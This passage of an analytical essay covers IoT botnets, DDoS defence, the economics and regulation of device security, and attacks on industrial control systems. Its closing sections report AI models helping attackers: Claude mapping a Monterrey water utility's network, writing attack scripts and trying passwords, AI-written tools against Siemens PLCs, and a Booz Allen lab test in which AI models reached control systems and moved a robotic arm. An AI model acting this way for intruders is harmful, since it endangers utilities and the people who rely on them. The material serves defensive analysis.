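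Cloudflare says its network can carry 500 Tbps, so the record attack would have used about 6% of it. It filters traffic in more than 330 cities, so traffic from a botnet with devices in many countries reaches many of these locations, and no single one has to absorb all of it. The filtering is also automatic, which is necessary when an attack lasts 35 seconds. Cloudflare sells protection and has an interest in describing it favorably, but the attacks on Krebs's website support the claim that large defenders can cope. In 2016, a 623 Gbps attack took the site down for days. In May 2025, Aisuru sent the site ten times as much traffic, and Google's Project Shield dealt with the attack.

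Some of the largest attacks weren't meant to do damage. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the 29.6 Tbps flood of October 2025 lasted a few seconds and hit a server built for measuring such attacks. It was apparently a test or a demonstration, and hardly anyone noticed. Such a record is good evidence of how much traffic a botnet can send but very weak evidence of harm.

There is no good estimate of the total harm. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attributes more than 300,000 attack commands to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars, which could ruin a small business but is modest relative to the botnets' size.

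### The takedown and the months after it

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against those four botnets, which had infected more than three million devices. US authorities seized domains and servers that the operators used to control the devices. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the main suspects behind Kimwolf were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old living in Germany. US prosecutors charged a Canadian man over Kimwolf in April, and he was later taken into custody in Ottawa, as Alaska Native News reported. A record-breaking botnet seems to have been within a teenager's abilities, unlike Stuxnet, which only a few organizations could have built.

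It is hard to tell how much the takedown achieved, partly because each company that counts attacks mainly sees the networks it serves. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare's third-quarter report (2026) suggests that the last decline may reflect the takedown. But the takedown came near the end of the first quarter, and the number of attacks of this size then rose sixfold before it fell. Perhaps rival operators took over the abandoned devices, as they had after Rapper Bot, though Cloudflare offers no evidence of that. Link11 saw 42% fewer attacks on its European customers in the first half of 2026 and partly credits the takedown, but Netscout counted nearly a quarter more attacks worldwide over the same period.

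Cloudflare also reported that in the first half of the year attackers had shifted from botnet floods to reflection and amplification. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a request to an ordinary server with the victim's address as the return address, so the server answers the victim. Amplification means the answer is much larger than the request. With CLDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in a company's directory of users and computers, it can be tens to hundreds of times larger. The attacker uses the combined capacity of many servers without infecting them. Mirai's code included the technique, but only 2.8% of its attacks in the 2017 study used it.

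The evidence for such a shift is mixed. CLDAP attacks increased nearly sevenfold between the first and second quarters. But the largest category in the second quarter was the DNS flood, at 40% of network-layer attacks. Cloudflare describes this as an attack in which a botnet sends requests straight to the victim's name servers. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports Netscout's finding that 64.4% of attacks in the same half-year went directly to the target, a share that had grown for three half-years in a row. In the third quarter, CLDAP fell to 0.05% of the attacks Cloudflare saw, although reflection through DNS servers rose to 3.4%.

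Cloudflare called that quarter one of "more swarms, fewer giants." It blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them were under 1 Gbps. Yet 46.5% of the traffic it blocked was Mirai-type. Mirai's code was ten years old by then, and new variants were still appearing.

### Who remains unprotected

An attack of under 1 Gbps can still take down an unprotected website. Netscout found that internet providers acted against only 23% of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026. Many of the rest may have been harmless, but providers often prioritize their shared equipment and sell protection for individual customers separately. DDoS-for-hire plans range from free to about $20,000 a month.

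Game hosts are more exposed to the giant attacks than most, since they are favorite targets and often have small budgets. TCPShield protects more than 50,000 Minecraft servers and charges little or nothing. After Aisuru hit TCPShield with more than 15 Tbps in October 2025, its network provider, OVH, told it to leave. The attacks had been congesting OVH's connections in Miami for weeks. Robert Coelho, who has defended game servers for years, told KrebsOnSecurity that enough capacity for such attacks now costs at least a million dollars a month.

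Attacks can also disrupt service for people who aren't their targets. Help Net Security describes some that sent billions of small packets per second, overwhelming parts of routers and disconnecting other customers. The traffic also has to leave the networks where the infected devices are, and Dobbins says many internet providers are much less prepared for outgoing floods than for incoming ones. An engineer at TCPShield's new provider saw 500 gigabits of attack traffic from Comcast's network alone and expected it to slow down other customers' connections, though Comcast said it was coping.

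Some targets can't move behind a large defender. A decentralized network, for example, has no central entrance where a company could filter the traffic. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in February 2026 the Kimwolf botnet disrupted I2P, an anonymity network that volunteers run on their own computers, for about a week. The disruption began around the time the botnet's operators started using I2P to hide their control servers from the police.

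A few large defenders make sense for those who can use them, because a network that can absorb 30 Tbps is too expensive for almost any single website but affordable when millions share it. Customers then depend on the defender's willingness to keep them. Krebs in 2016 and TCPShield in 2025 both lost their protection when they needed it most. Customers also depend on the defender's systems working. Cloudflare says it protects more than 20% of the web. Its protection makes an attack on any one of those sites less likely to succeed, but a failure at Cloudflare could affect all of them at once, as Dyn's failure affected its customers in 2016.

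## Why security lagged behind connection

A unique password on each camera would have blocked Mirai's method of infection in 2016, and would probably have cost the makers very little. Many makers didn't provide one, and companies such as Cloudflare now spend heavily on absorbing the traffic from hijacked devices. The usual explanation is that neither the buyer nor the maker of a hijacked camera suffers much when it attacks somebody else. This explains botnets better than it explains a town that leaves its own pump on the public internet, because the town itself would suffer if the pump were attacked. Security also lagged because buyers can't see how secure a product is, equipment often outlives its support, and several companies may share responsibility for one device.

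### Who pays for a hijacked camera

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a security fix costs $2 per camera. It saves the owner $0.10, because the home internet connection is a little faster when the camera isn't being used in attacks, and it saves other people $5.

owner's gain = $0.10 − $2 = −$1.90

society's gain = $0.10 + $5 − $2 = $3.10

Few owners will pay $2 for a security fix that saves them ten cents, and a maker that adds the fix anyway has to charge more than its competitors or earn less. So few cameras get the fix, though society would gain $3.10 per camera, or $6.2 million for a botnet of two million cameras.

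The economist Hal Varian made this argument about DDoS attacks in 2000. As Anderson (2001) recounts in *Why Information Security is Hard*, Varian thought people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers attacking Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument, made by Camp and Wolfram in 2000, that compares an insecure computer to a coal fire whose owner doesn't pay for the smoke. Varian wanted to charge the operators of the networks where attack traffic originates. In the example, an operator who had to pay the $5 would gladly spend $2 to avoid it, or press its customers to do so.

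This fits Mirai closely, because the infected cameras kept working and their owners didn't know the victims. It also fits the customers who kept their infected television boxes after their internet provider warned them, although some didn't believe the warning. But the owner's share of the harm can be more than ten cents. Kimwolf's operators sold access to people's home internet connections, and an owner who understood this might well pay $2 to prevent it.

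### What buyers can't see

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller can tell them apart. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons," worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell which is which will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a maker of secure cameras can't recover the extra cost of security if shoppers can't tell its cameras from insecure ones.

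*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objected that sellers of security know as little as buyers do. Some of Anderson's arithmetic supports this. He imagines a program with a million bugs and a defender who can test it for ten million hours a year. After a year the defender has found 100,000 of the bugs, so there is a 10% chance that these include the one bug an attacker found in 1,000 hours. Even a very thorough seller wouldn't know how secure such a program is. But Akerlof's model works well for qualities that the seller knows or controls. A camera maker, for example, knows whether every unit has the same password and can decide how long to issue updates.

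Researchers can also check update periods. Without this information, buyers can't know how long a connected product will keep working as advertised, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out in *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting*. The FTC looked at 184 devices and found that nearly 89% of the makers' web pages didn't give the period. *Missing, Present and Conflicting* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) examined over 34,000 product pages in European online stores. Price was a poor guide to the update period. At one Dutch store, more expensive security cameras tended to have slightly shorter periods.

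Shoppers do seem to care how long a device will get updates when someone tells them. In survey research that Vetrivel and colleagues cite, the update period explained 8% to 35% of the variation in people's choices. A label could therefore help, but only with the problem of hidden quality. A perfectly informed buyer in the earlier example still saves ten cents, because the label doesn't make the buyer bear the other $5.

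The label also has to be reliable. Anderson warns that makers who pay for their own security evaluations will shop around for the most lenient evaluator. That may partly explain why most of the flawed industrial products that Wetzels and colleagues studied held a security certification.

### Devices that outlive their updates

On the two Dutch shopping sites in the study by Vetrivel and colleagues, security cameras most commonly came with a promise of 12 or 24 months of updates, counted from the model's introduction. Someone who buys a camera with a 24-month promise a year after its launch and keeps it for six years may go five of those years without updates. *IDIoT* (2017), a paper on securing home devices, observes that many simple devices will outlive their support, and some will outlive their manufacturers. Industrial controllers stay in service for decades.

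Age can't be the original cause, though, because Mirai's cameras and Kimwolf's television boxes were insecure when they left the factory, and most new industrial projects still use insecure protocols. Long lifetimes prolong weaknesses that exist for other reasons. They also mean that a law about new products takes years to improve the devices in use.

### Between the owner, the installer and the carrier

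A pump station may have an owner, an integrator (who assembles and installs the equipment), a vendor and a mobile carrier, and each may assume that another is looking after security. Anderson expects trouble wherever the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. His best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

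At a utility, this problem ought to be easier to solve than the externality, because the utility has a contract with its integrator, while the victim of a DDoS attack has none with the owners of the cameras. The utility can insist that the integrator change the default passwords and list every modem. Some of the equipment in Poland still had the installers' usual passwords, so perhaps the owners didn't know they needed to ask.

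Shoppers face similar confusion about how long a device will receive updates. For one Samsung television, Vetrivel and colleagues found a promise of at least two years of updates at the Dutch store bol.com, at least five on Samsung's website and eight in an EU database. The store's promise may carry the most legal weight, because the buyer's contract is with the store. The researchers suspect that stores may deliberately promise too little.

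### Why a utility neglects its own pumps

When a utility loses control of its pumps, most of the harm falls on the utility itself and the residents who pay for its service. Neighboring towns may have to lend crews and parts, but this externality is far smaller than that of a hijacked camera. Small budgets and rare incidents therefore explain more of the lag in utilities' security than externalities do.

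Suppose a small utility expects one serious attack in 200 years, at a cost of $500,000. Its expected loss is $2,500 a year, so a security contract at $20,000 a year looks like a bad purchase, even if the utility would bear the entire loss. If it expected an attack every 20 years, the expected loss would be $25,000 a year and the contract would be worth buying. These numbers are invented, but a utility using the same reasoning could reasonably leave its pumps unprotected for years and then find that the risk had changed. The attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026 should have raised many utilities' estimates of the risk.

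Braham, a Minnesota city of just under 2,000 people, was among the targets. Its mayor told Scripps News (*Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms*) that the attack did no damage but could have left the city without water, and that anything related to IT is expensive. The American Water Works Association, an industry group, called water utilities "historically under-resourced" in a 2026 letter to Congress, though it was asking for federal money and so had an interest in saying this.

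Lack of money, too, probably explains only part of the lag. Taking a pump's modem off the public internet should cost much less than a full security program, but somebody has to know that the modem exists and understand why its connection is a risk. A town with only a few water workers may have nobody who does.

### From Mirai to the law

California passed the first of the new device laws, SB-327, in 2018. It took effect on January 1, 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Enacts First IoT Security Law in U.S.* The law requires connected devices to have a "reasonable security feature." A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this standard if each unit has its own password or if the user must set a new one before first use. The law specifies no penalties, and consumers can't sue under it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Passes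 New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. In Australia, similar password rules cover most household devices made since March 4, 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*.

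The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers software and complex industrial systems as well as household devices, so it also applies to companies that make pump controllers. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, products must be secure by default, and manufacturers must provide updates for as long as a product is expected to be used, with a minimum of five years. Mondaq's *2026 Cybersecurity Countdown* gives the full timetable.

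A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, applies to operators rather than products. It requires medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy and water to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from | Years after Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB-327 | makers of connected devices sold in the state | January 2020 | 3.4 |
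| UK PSTI Act | makers and sellers of consumer devices | April 2024 | 7.7 |
| EU NIS2 directive | operators in critical sectors | October 2024 | 8.2 |
| Australian device rules | makers and suppliers of household devices | March 2026 | 9.6 |
| EU CRA, reporting duties | manufacturers | September 2026 | 10.1 |
| EU CRA, main duties | manufacturers, importers and distributors | December 2027 | 11.4 |

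The count starts on August 1, 2016, when Mirai began to spread. It is a rough measure, because lawmakers weren't responding only to Mirai. It also overstates how long European utilities went without rules, since NIS2 replaced a weaker directive from 2016.

The United States has no binding federal equivalent for consumer devices. The White House announced a voluntary label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023. The program's first lead administrator withdrew in December 2025, partly because the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had concerns about the administrator's ties to China. As of November 2026, according to Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the FCC still had to settle the security requirements and tests, and hoped to see labels on products in 2027. Makers may hesitate to use the label because it doesn't protect them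 from lawsuits if a labeled product proves insecure.

The North American power grid had cybersecurity rules long before Mirai. Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory in 2005, two years after a major accidental blackout, and federal regulators approved the first cybersecurity standards in 2008. An industry body writes the standards, and the regulators oversee that body. The standards cover the high-voltage system but largely leave out local distribution companies, the kind that attackers hit in Ukraine in 2015.

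American water systems still have no comparable standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a memorandum telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular reviews of water systems, but withdrew it after states challenged its authority, as MeriTalk reports in *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA's Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*. Two Democratic senators introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act on August 10, 2026, which would give the EPA that authority and add $300 million a year in funding. Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026).

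The industry group AWWA said in an August 2026 statement that it wants national minimum requirements, though not the same ones for every utility. It supports a different bill, under which an independent organization would write the rules and the EPA would oversee that organization, similar to how the power grid is regulated. The dispute is now largely about who writes the rules and who pays.

### Whether the rules have worked

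The simplest test would compare default passwords on similar devices before and after the laws took effect, but no such study seems to exist. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a paper on security advice for device owners, cites a survey of 270 consumer devices. The survey found documentation for 170, and 4.7% of those, or about eight devices, came with a default password. *Am I Just Dumb?* also examined six devices, including a security camera, and found no shared default password on any of them. These results are consistent with the laws having worked, but makers could also have learned from Mirai without them. Documentation can also be wrong, and the makers of the worst devices may not publish any.

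A password ban also covers only one kind of weakness. It wouldn't have stopped Kimwolf, which needed no password to infect television boxes.

The evidence about disclosure rules is better. Since 2020 the Dutch consumer authority has required large online stores to state how long devices will receive updates. Vetrivel and colleagues found this information on 33% to 64% of bol.com's product pages, depending on the type of device. At another Dutch store, Coolblue, the share ranged from 0% for printers to 92% for watches. On six European Amazon sites, only 51 pages for these devices, or 0.3%, gave an end date for updates. Eighteen of those dates had already passed when the researchers began collecting data, and two were in 2083. The discount site Temu gave no update periods. The researchers attribute the higher Dutch rates to active enforcement, which is plausible, but Amazon's Dutch site gave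 a date for at most 4% of any type of device.

The researchers think the UK law has had little effect. Amazon's British site gave update periods almost as rarely as the other sites, and manufacturers' own websites gave one for only 18% to 50% of the devices checked, depending on the type. But the researchers had picked those devices from Dutch stores, so the figures may not reflect the products sold in Britain. Which?, a British consumer group, reports in *How long will your smart tech last?* that most brands had a public update policy within days of the law taking effect, though almost a quarter did not.

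The share of makers that tell researchers how to report a flaw rose from 35.6% to 40.5% in a year, according to Commsrisk. IoT Insider attributes many of the improvements to the UK law and the approaching CRA. But only 136 of 491 makers also gave a timetable for responding. At five percentage points a year, it would take another twelve years for every maker to have a reporting policy.

Exposure of industrial systems has fallen in Europe, the region with some of the strictest rules. Its share of the world's exposed industrial hosts went from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Censys suggests that NIS2 may be one factor but says the data don't establish a cause. A share can also fall because other regions grow, and Asia's rose from 22% to 25%, according to Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview*. Applying the shares to Censys's global totals gives the number of hosts in Europe:

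2024: 36.5% × 129,000 ≈ 47,000

2026: 32% × 134,000 ≈ 43,000

Europe's exposure fell by about 9%. Growth elsewhere accounts for roughly half of the drop in Europe's share, since it alone would have reduced that share to about 34%. The fall of 4,000 hosts is about as large as the correction Censys made to its global count in August 2026.

NIS2 is a doubtful explanation because of where in Europe the decline occurred. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline in share. Italy and Belgium had put the directive into national law by the deadline, but France hadn't. A large carrier could produce a similar pattern by changing how it assigns addresses to modems, and nobody has ruled that out.

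### Cost, slow standards and imported devices

Opponents of regulation can point to its cost. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a UK government survey, manufacturers found compliance more complex, uncertain and expensive than expected. Many didn't know whether the law covered products that connect only through Bluetooth. In the earlier example, requiring the $2 fix is worthwhile as long as the total cost stays below $5.10 per camera. If paperwork and testing raised that total to $6, society would lose $0.90 on each one. The real figures are unknown. In August 2026 the UK government was still asking businesses about costs for its interim review of the law, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS*.

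Detailed rules also need technical standards, which take time to write. *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward*, from SC Media UK, reports that a European standards body published drafts for 17 kinds of product in August 2026 and expected final versions in December. That schedule leaves makers about a year before the CRA's main duties apply. The delay is a stronger reason to avoid elaborate rules than simple ones. California's password rule took effect within three and a half years of Mirai because makers can follow it without waiting for a standard.

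*IDIoT* raises the objection that companies will do exactly the minimum required. Data on televisions suggest this is right. EU rules require eight years of security updates for them, and on some shopping sites up to 93.5% of televisions were listed with exactly eight. But a minimum can still do a lot of good if lawmakers set it high enough. Eight years is far longer than the one or two that Dutch stores most often listed for security cameras, which have no such rule. The real gap may be smaller, because camera makers often promised more years of updates on their own websites than the stores listed.

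Imported devices are harder to regulate because the maker may be out of the regulator's reach. The CRA applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, as PYMNTS notes in *Europe's Cybersecurity Clock Is Ticking* (2026), but it is hard to collect a fine from a small foreign firm that sells through an online marketplace. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, therefore extends liability to importers, online platforms and the companies that store and ship the goods. The Dutch authority similarly regulated stores instead of thousands of manufacturers.

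Strict rules in one country could also improve products sold in others. Schneier, in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*, expects the British ban to have this effect, presumably because it is easier to make one version of a camera than two. Vetrivel and colleagues found little sign of such an effect for update periods, which often appeared on one country's Amazon site and not on another's. That doesn't refute Schneier, because listing an update period, unlike removing a default password, doesn't require changing the product.

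The United States has chosen to keep some products out. The FCC no longer approves new models of foreign-made consumer routers, and in July 2026 it added foreign-made robots and internet-connected power inverters, which link solar panels to the grid, to the ban (Mondaq's *The FCC Reaches Deeper Into The Grid*). The ban applies regardless of how secure a particular product is, and it doesn't remove devices that people already own. The FCC had to waive one of its rules so that makers of the newly listed products could keep sending software updates to models it had already approved.

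## From access to physical damage, and how AI changes the step

Strangers can reach well over 100,000 industrial devices over the public internet, yet attacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Censys's latest total is about 134,000 exposed hosts, which makes roughly one attack a year for every 2,350 of them:

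134,000 ÷ 57 ≈ 2,350

The ratio is crude because an attack can do physical damage without passing through an exposed controller, as Stuxnet did. The rate for exposed controllers may therefore be even lower. It could also be higher, because victims don't recognize every attack. The smaller heat and power plant in Poland at first blamed its stoppage on a contractor. But Waterfall has a commercial reason to count generously, which makes its low figure more credible.

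### The skeptics' case

The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known argument that people exaggerate the danger, in an article (2012) and a book (2013) both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Rid holds that an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions and classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

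This is mainly an argument about what to call such attacks. By Rid's definitions, a hacker who wrecks a factory has committed sabotage, and wrecking a hundred factories could be a hundred acts of sabotage. Whether the number of such attacks stays low depends on why it has been low so far. Intruders may not know how to break the machinery, staff may keep the process running by hand, other equipment may make up for the loss, or attackers may choose not to do damage. The events of 2026 give some evidence on each of these explanations.

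### What an intruder has to know

Sending a command to an unprotected controller is easy, but choosing one that does lasting harm is much harder. A stranger who stops the town's pump causes a nuisance, because the tower still holds water and somebody will restart the pump. To break the pump, the stranger would have to know which conditions would break it and whether a safety device would prevent them. Stuxnet's developers needed that kind of knowledge about centrifuges. This is knowledge of engineering rather than computing, and people usually acquire it by working in an industry for years.

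Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* uses attackers' lack of know-how to explain the attacks in a review of the second quarter of 2026 by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial team of a Russian security company. Most of the roughly forty incidents in the review were ordinary attacks such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers call many of the attempts on automation systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy."

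One attempt succeeded when an intruder took manual control of refrigeration valves at an Israeli food producer, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week on repairs, partly because they had to rework the whole system to fit replacement compressors that didn't match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it says the Iranian state uses for such operations.

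The security company Darktrace found that ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deletes itself instead of attacking because of a mistake in the code that checks whether it has reached the right target. Darktrace thinks a working version could have done real damage by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. That seems to overstate the threat, since the function meant to do this only adds some text to a configuration file. Only the code that copies the malware to USB sticks works.

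The evidence is too weak to support Help Net Security's claim that knowledge of the machinery explains the whole difference between these two cases. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of a programming error, which is little evidence of what its author knew about desalination. The intruder at the food plant probably understood refrigeration, but someone opening valves at random might have got the same result. Some damage requires no knowledge of the process. The attackers in Poland ruined controllers by loading corrupted firmware, and in a separate case the food plant intruder wiped a controller's configuration.

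Cato Networks, a network security company, has a broader sample. Between September and November 2025, it saw more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from Modbus devices, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write data, which could change what a device does, came from a single machine. So many people look at industrial equipment and very few try to change anything, though we can't tell from these numbers whether the rest didn't know how or didn't want to.

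Attackers can also steal the knowledge they lack. US agencies have been tracking a group that they believe has ties to Iran. Since at least March 2026, it has been getting into controllers at water systems, energy sites and government facilities. The group copied project files, which contain the program a controller runs, and altered the readings on operators' screens. Dragos found in its annual report for 2026 that several groups were mapping control loops to learn how to disrupt them, whereas earlier intruders had mostly just looked around. This work takes time. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted that as an advantage for defenders because it gives them longer to catch the intruder.

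### Manual operation and spare capacity

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Most of the confirmed cases involved PLCs and other equipment for remote monitoring and control, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. In Braham, workers noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The tower typically holds about two days' worth of water, and no resident lost service. In South St. Paul, public works staff switched to manual operation and kept water and wastewater services running.

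State officials said nobody had reported any compromise of Minnesota's water supply. At the end of July, no city had asked residents to change how they used their drinking water, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater systems in at least seven US states over about six months, causing flooding and losses of pressure. A loss of pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes, so utilities often respond by telling people to boil their water.

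It is still unclear who attacked Minnesota. Neither the state nor the federal government had publicly blamed anyone when CBS News reported on the attacks, and the FBI declined to give details. Investigators were considering Iran, but also someone trying to look Iranian. Minnesota officials hadn't confirmed that a single group was behind every incident. The security company Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran that has attacked small water utilities before, but this is an inference from a pattern. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry that also mentions Iran without presenting direct evidence.

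The same month, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, recounts that the Telegraph blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, while the British government confirmed the incident but attributed it to nobody. A government spokesperson said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. That is believable, because the Financial Times identified the site as a peaker plant, one that generates only when demand is high. Many of these plants run for a few hours a week. If this one normally ran for five hours a week, four days offline cost the grid about three hours of its output:

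5 hours × 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 3 hours

Britain has dozens of peaker plants, so if an attacker shut one down, others could cover for it. The remaining plants would be much less able to do so if the attacker shut down many on a cold evening, when the grid needs them most.

Manual operation also has limits, because it needs working equipment and enough people. Staff can't run a refrigeration plant by hand if its compressors are wrecked, and a utility that relies on SCADA to run thirty pumps may not be able to find thirty people on the morning of an attack. Help Net Security points to a shortage of engineers who understand both control systems and networks, many of whom are retiring. CISA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts published guidance on July 28 on isolating essential systems, and CISA urged operators to plan and practice running them by hand or through a separate SCADA path.

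### Whether attackers are holding back

Criminals have little reason to break machinery. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organized groups want money, and that hurting people is bad for business. States probably hold back because the target could retaliate in kind, according to the same article.

The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran should be a good test of this, since a state in an open conflict has less reason to hold back. The small effect of the attacks in Minnesota could mean that Iran, if it was behind them, still chose to limit the damage. It could equally mean that the attackers didn't know how to do more, or that the utilities recovered quickly. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

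Some attackers aren't holding back. Attackers destroyed compressors in Israel, and according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. Restraint is also the least dependable protection, because a government can end it with an order, without acquiring any new skill. Dragos thinks the people behind several groups have already told them to get ready to act.

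### Three chances to fail

In the formula for expected harm, k was the chance that an intruder can turn access into damage. It can be split into three parts:

k = r × d × s

Here r is the chance that the intruder finds the industrial equipment and gets it to accept commands, d is the chance that the intruder picks commands that would do damage, and s is the chance that safety devices, staff and spare capacity fail to prevent it. Suppose the values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25:

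0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005

One intruder in 200 then does damage. If AI triples both r and d and leaves s alone, the result is nine times as high:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.045

These invented numbers show why moderate help at two stages could matter a great deal. But even an intruder who always gets in and always knows what to do would succeed only a quarter of the time, because AI doesn't remove the water stored in the tower or the staff on site. This limit isn't entirely fixed. An attacker who understands the safeguards can choose commands that get around them, as Stuxnet's developers did, so s may rise along with d.

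So far there is a fair amount of evidence that AI raises r. There is much less about d.

### The Monterrey water utility

The clearest case outside a laboratory is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organizations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help with those from the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of the utility files, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data that came back.

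In January the intruder got into the utility's office network and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office, identified it as a possible route to the control systems, and rated it an important target. The intruder had told Claude nothing about industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude then read the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of passwords on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the control systems.

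Dragos concludes that the AI contributed speed rather than new methods. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the main tool, a script whose 49 modules used techniques that anyone can look up. Claude kept revising the script as parts of it failed, and work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. In Dragos's view, current models don't give attackers any new capability specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has little commercial reason to play down the threat.

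At Monterrey, Claude identified one server among many as a route to industrial equipment, which raises r. The attempt failed at the password, so we don't know whether Claude could have helped to damage a pump. At the Israeli food plant, the scarce knowledge was how to destroy a compressor. The Monterrey case therefore doesn't support Help Net Security's stronger conclusion that the model supplied exactly what had been keeping these attacks rare.

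The case is more worrying when we consider how many people might attempt an attack, which the formula leaves out. This intruder was looking for data to steal and had no plan to attack a control system until the model identified one. Many thieves get into utilities' office networks, and most presumably never notice the industrial systems. If their tools now identify those systems for them, attempts could increase even if no more people set out to attack water systems.

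### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 19, 2026) warns of a more deliberate effort. The attackers, whom the agencies don't name, use services such as Censys to look for exposed Siemens controllers. They then read and change data on the controllers using scripts written with AI's help and disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The targets include both old and current models, some of them built for safety functions. The agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time that such tools require.

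The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing to cause disruption later, by testing their tools on particular controller models and reading data to understand the plants. The advisory describes what an attack could do but doesn't report any physical damage or how much time or expertise AI saved. The attackers already had other resources, including known flaws, default passwords and a public software library for communicating with these controllers.

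Most of the agencies' advice would have been the same without AI: take the controllers off the internet, set passwords, install updates and keep a list of what you own. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent but that the main lesson is still to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

### Eight objectives in a laboratory

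Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, published the most direct test of AI against industrial equipment on October 6, 2026. It built an isolated model of a factory in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and divided the network into zones like those of a working plant. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the operators gave two advanced AI models the network's boundaries and some general direction, but no source code, technical documents or specialist guidance. The models needed human approval before using any exploit or taking any action with a physical effect.

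The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defenses to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm, worked out its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

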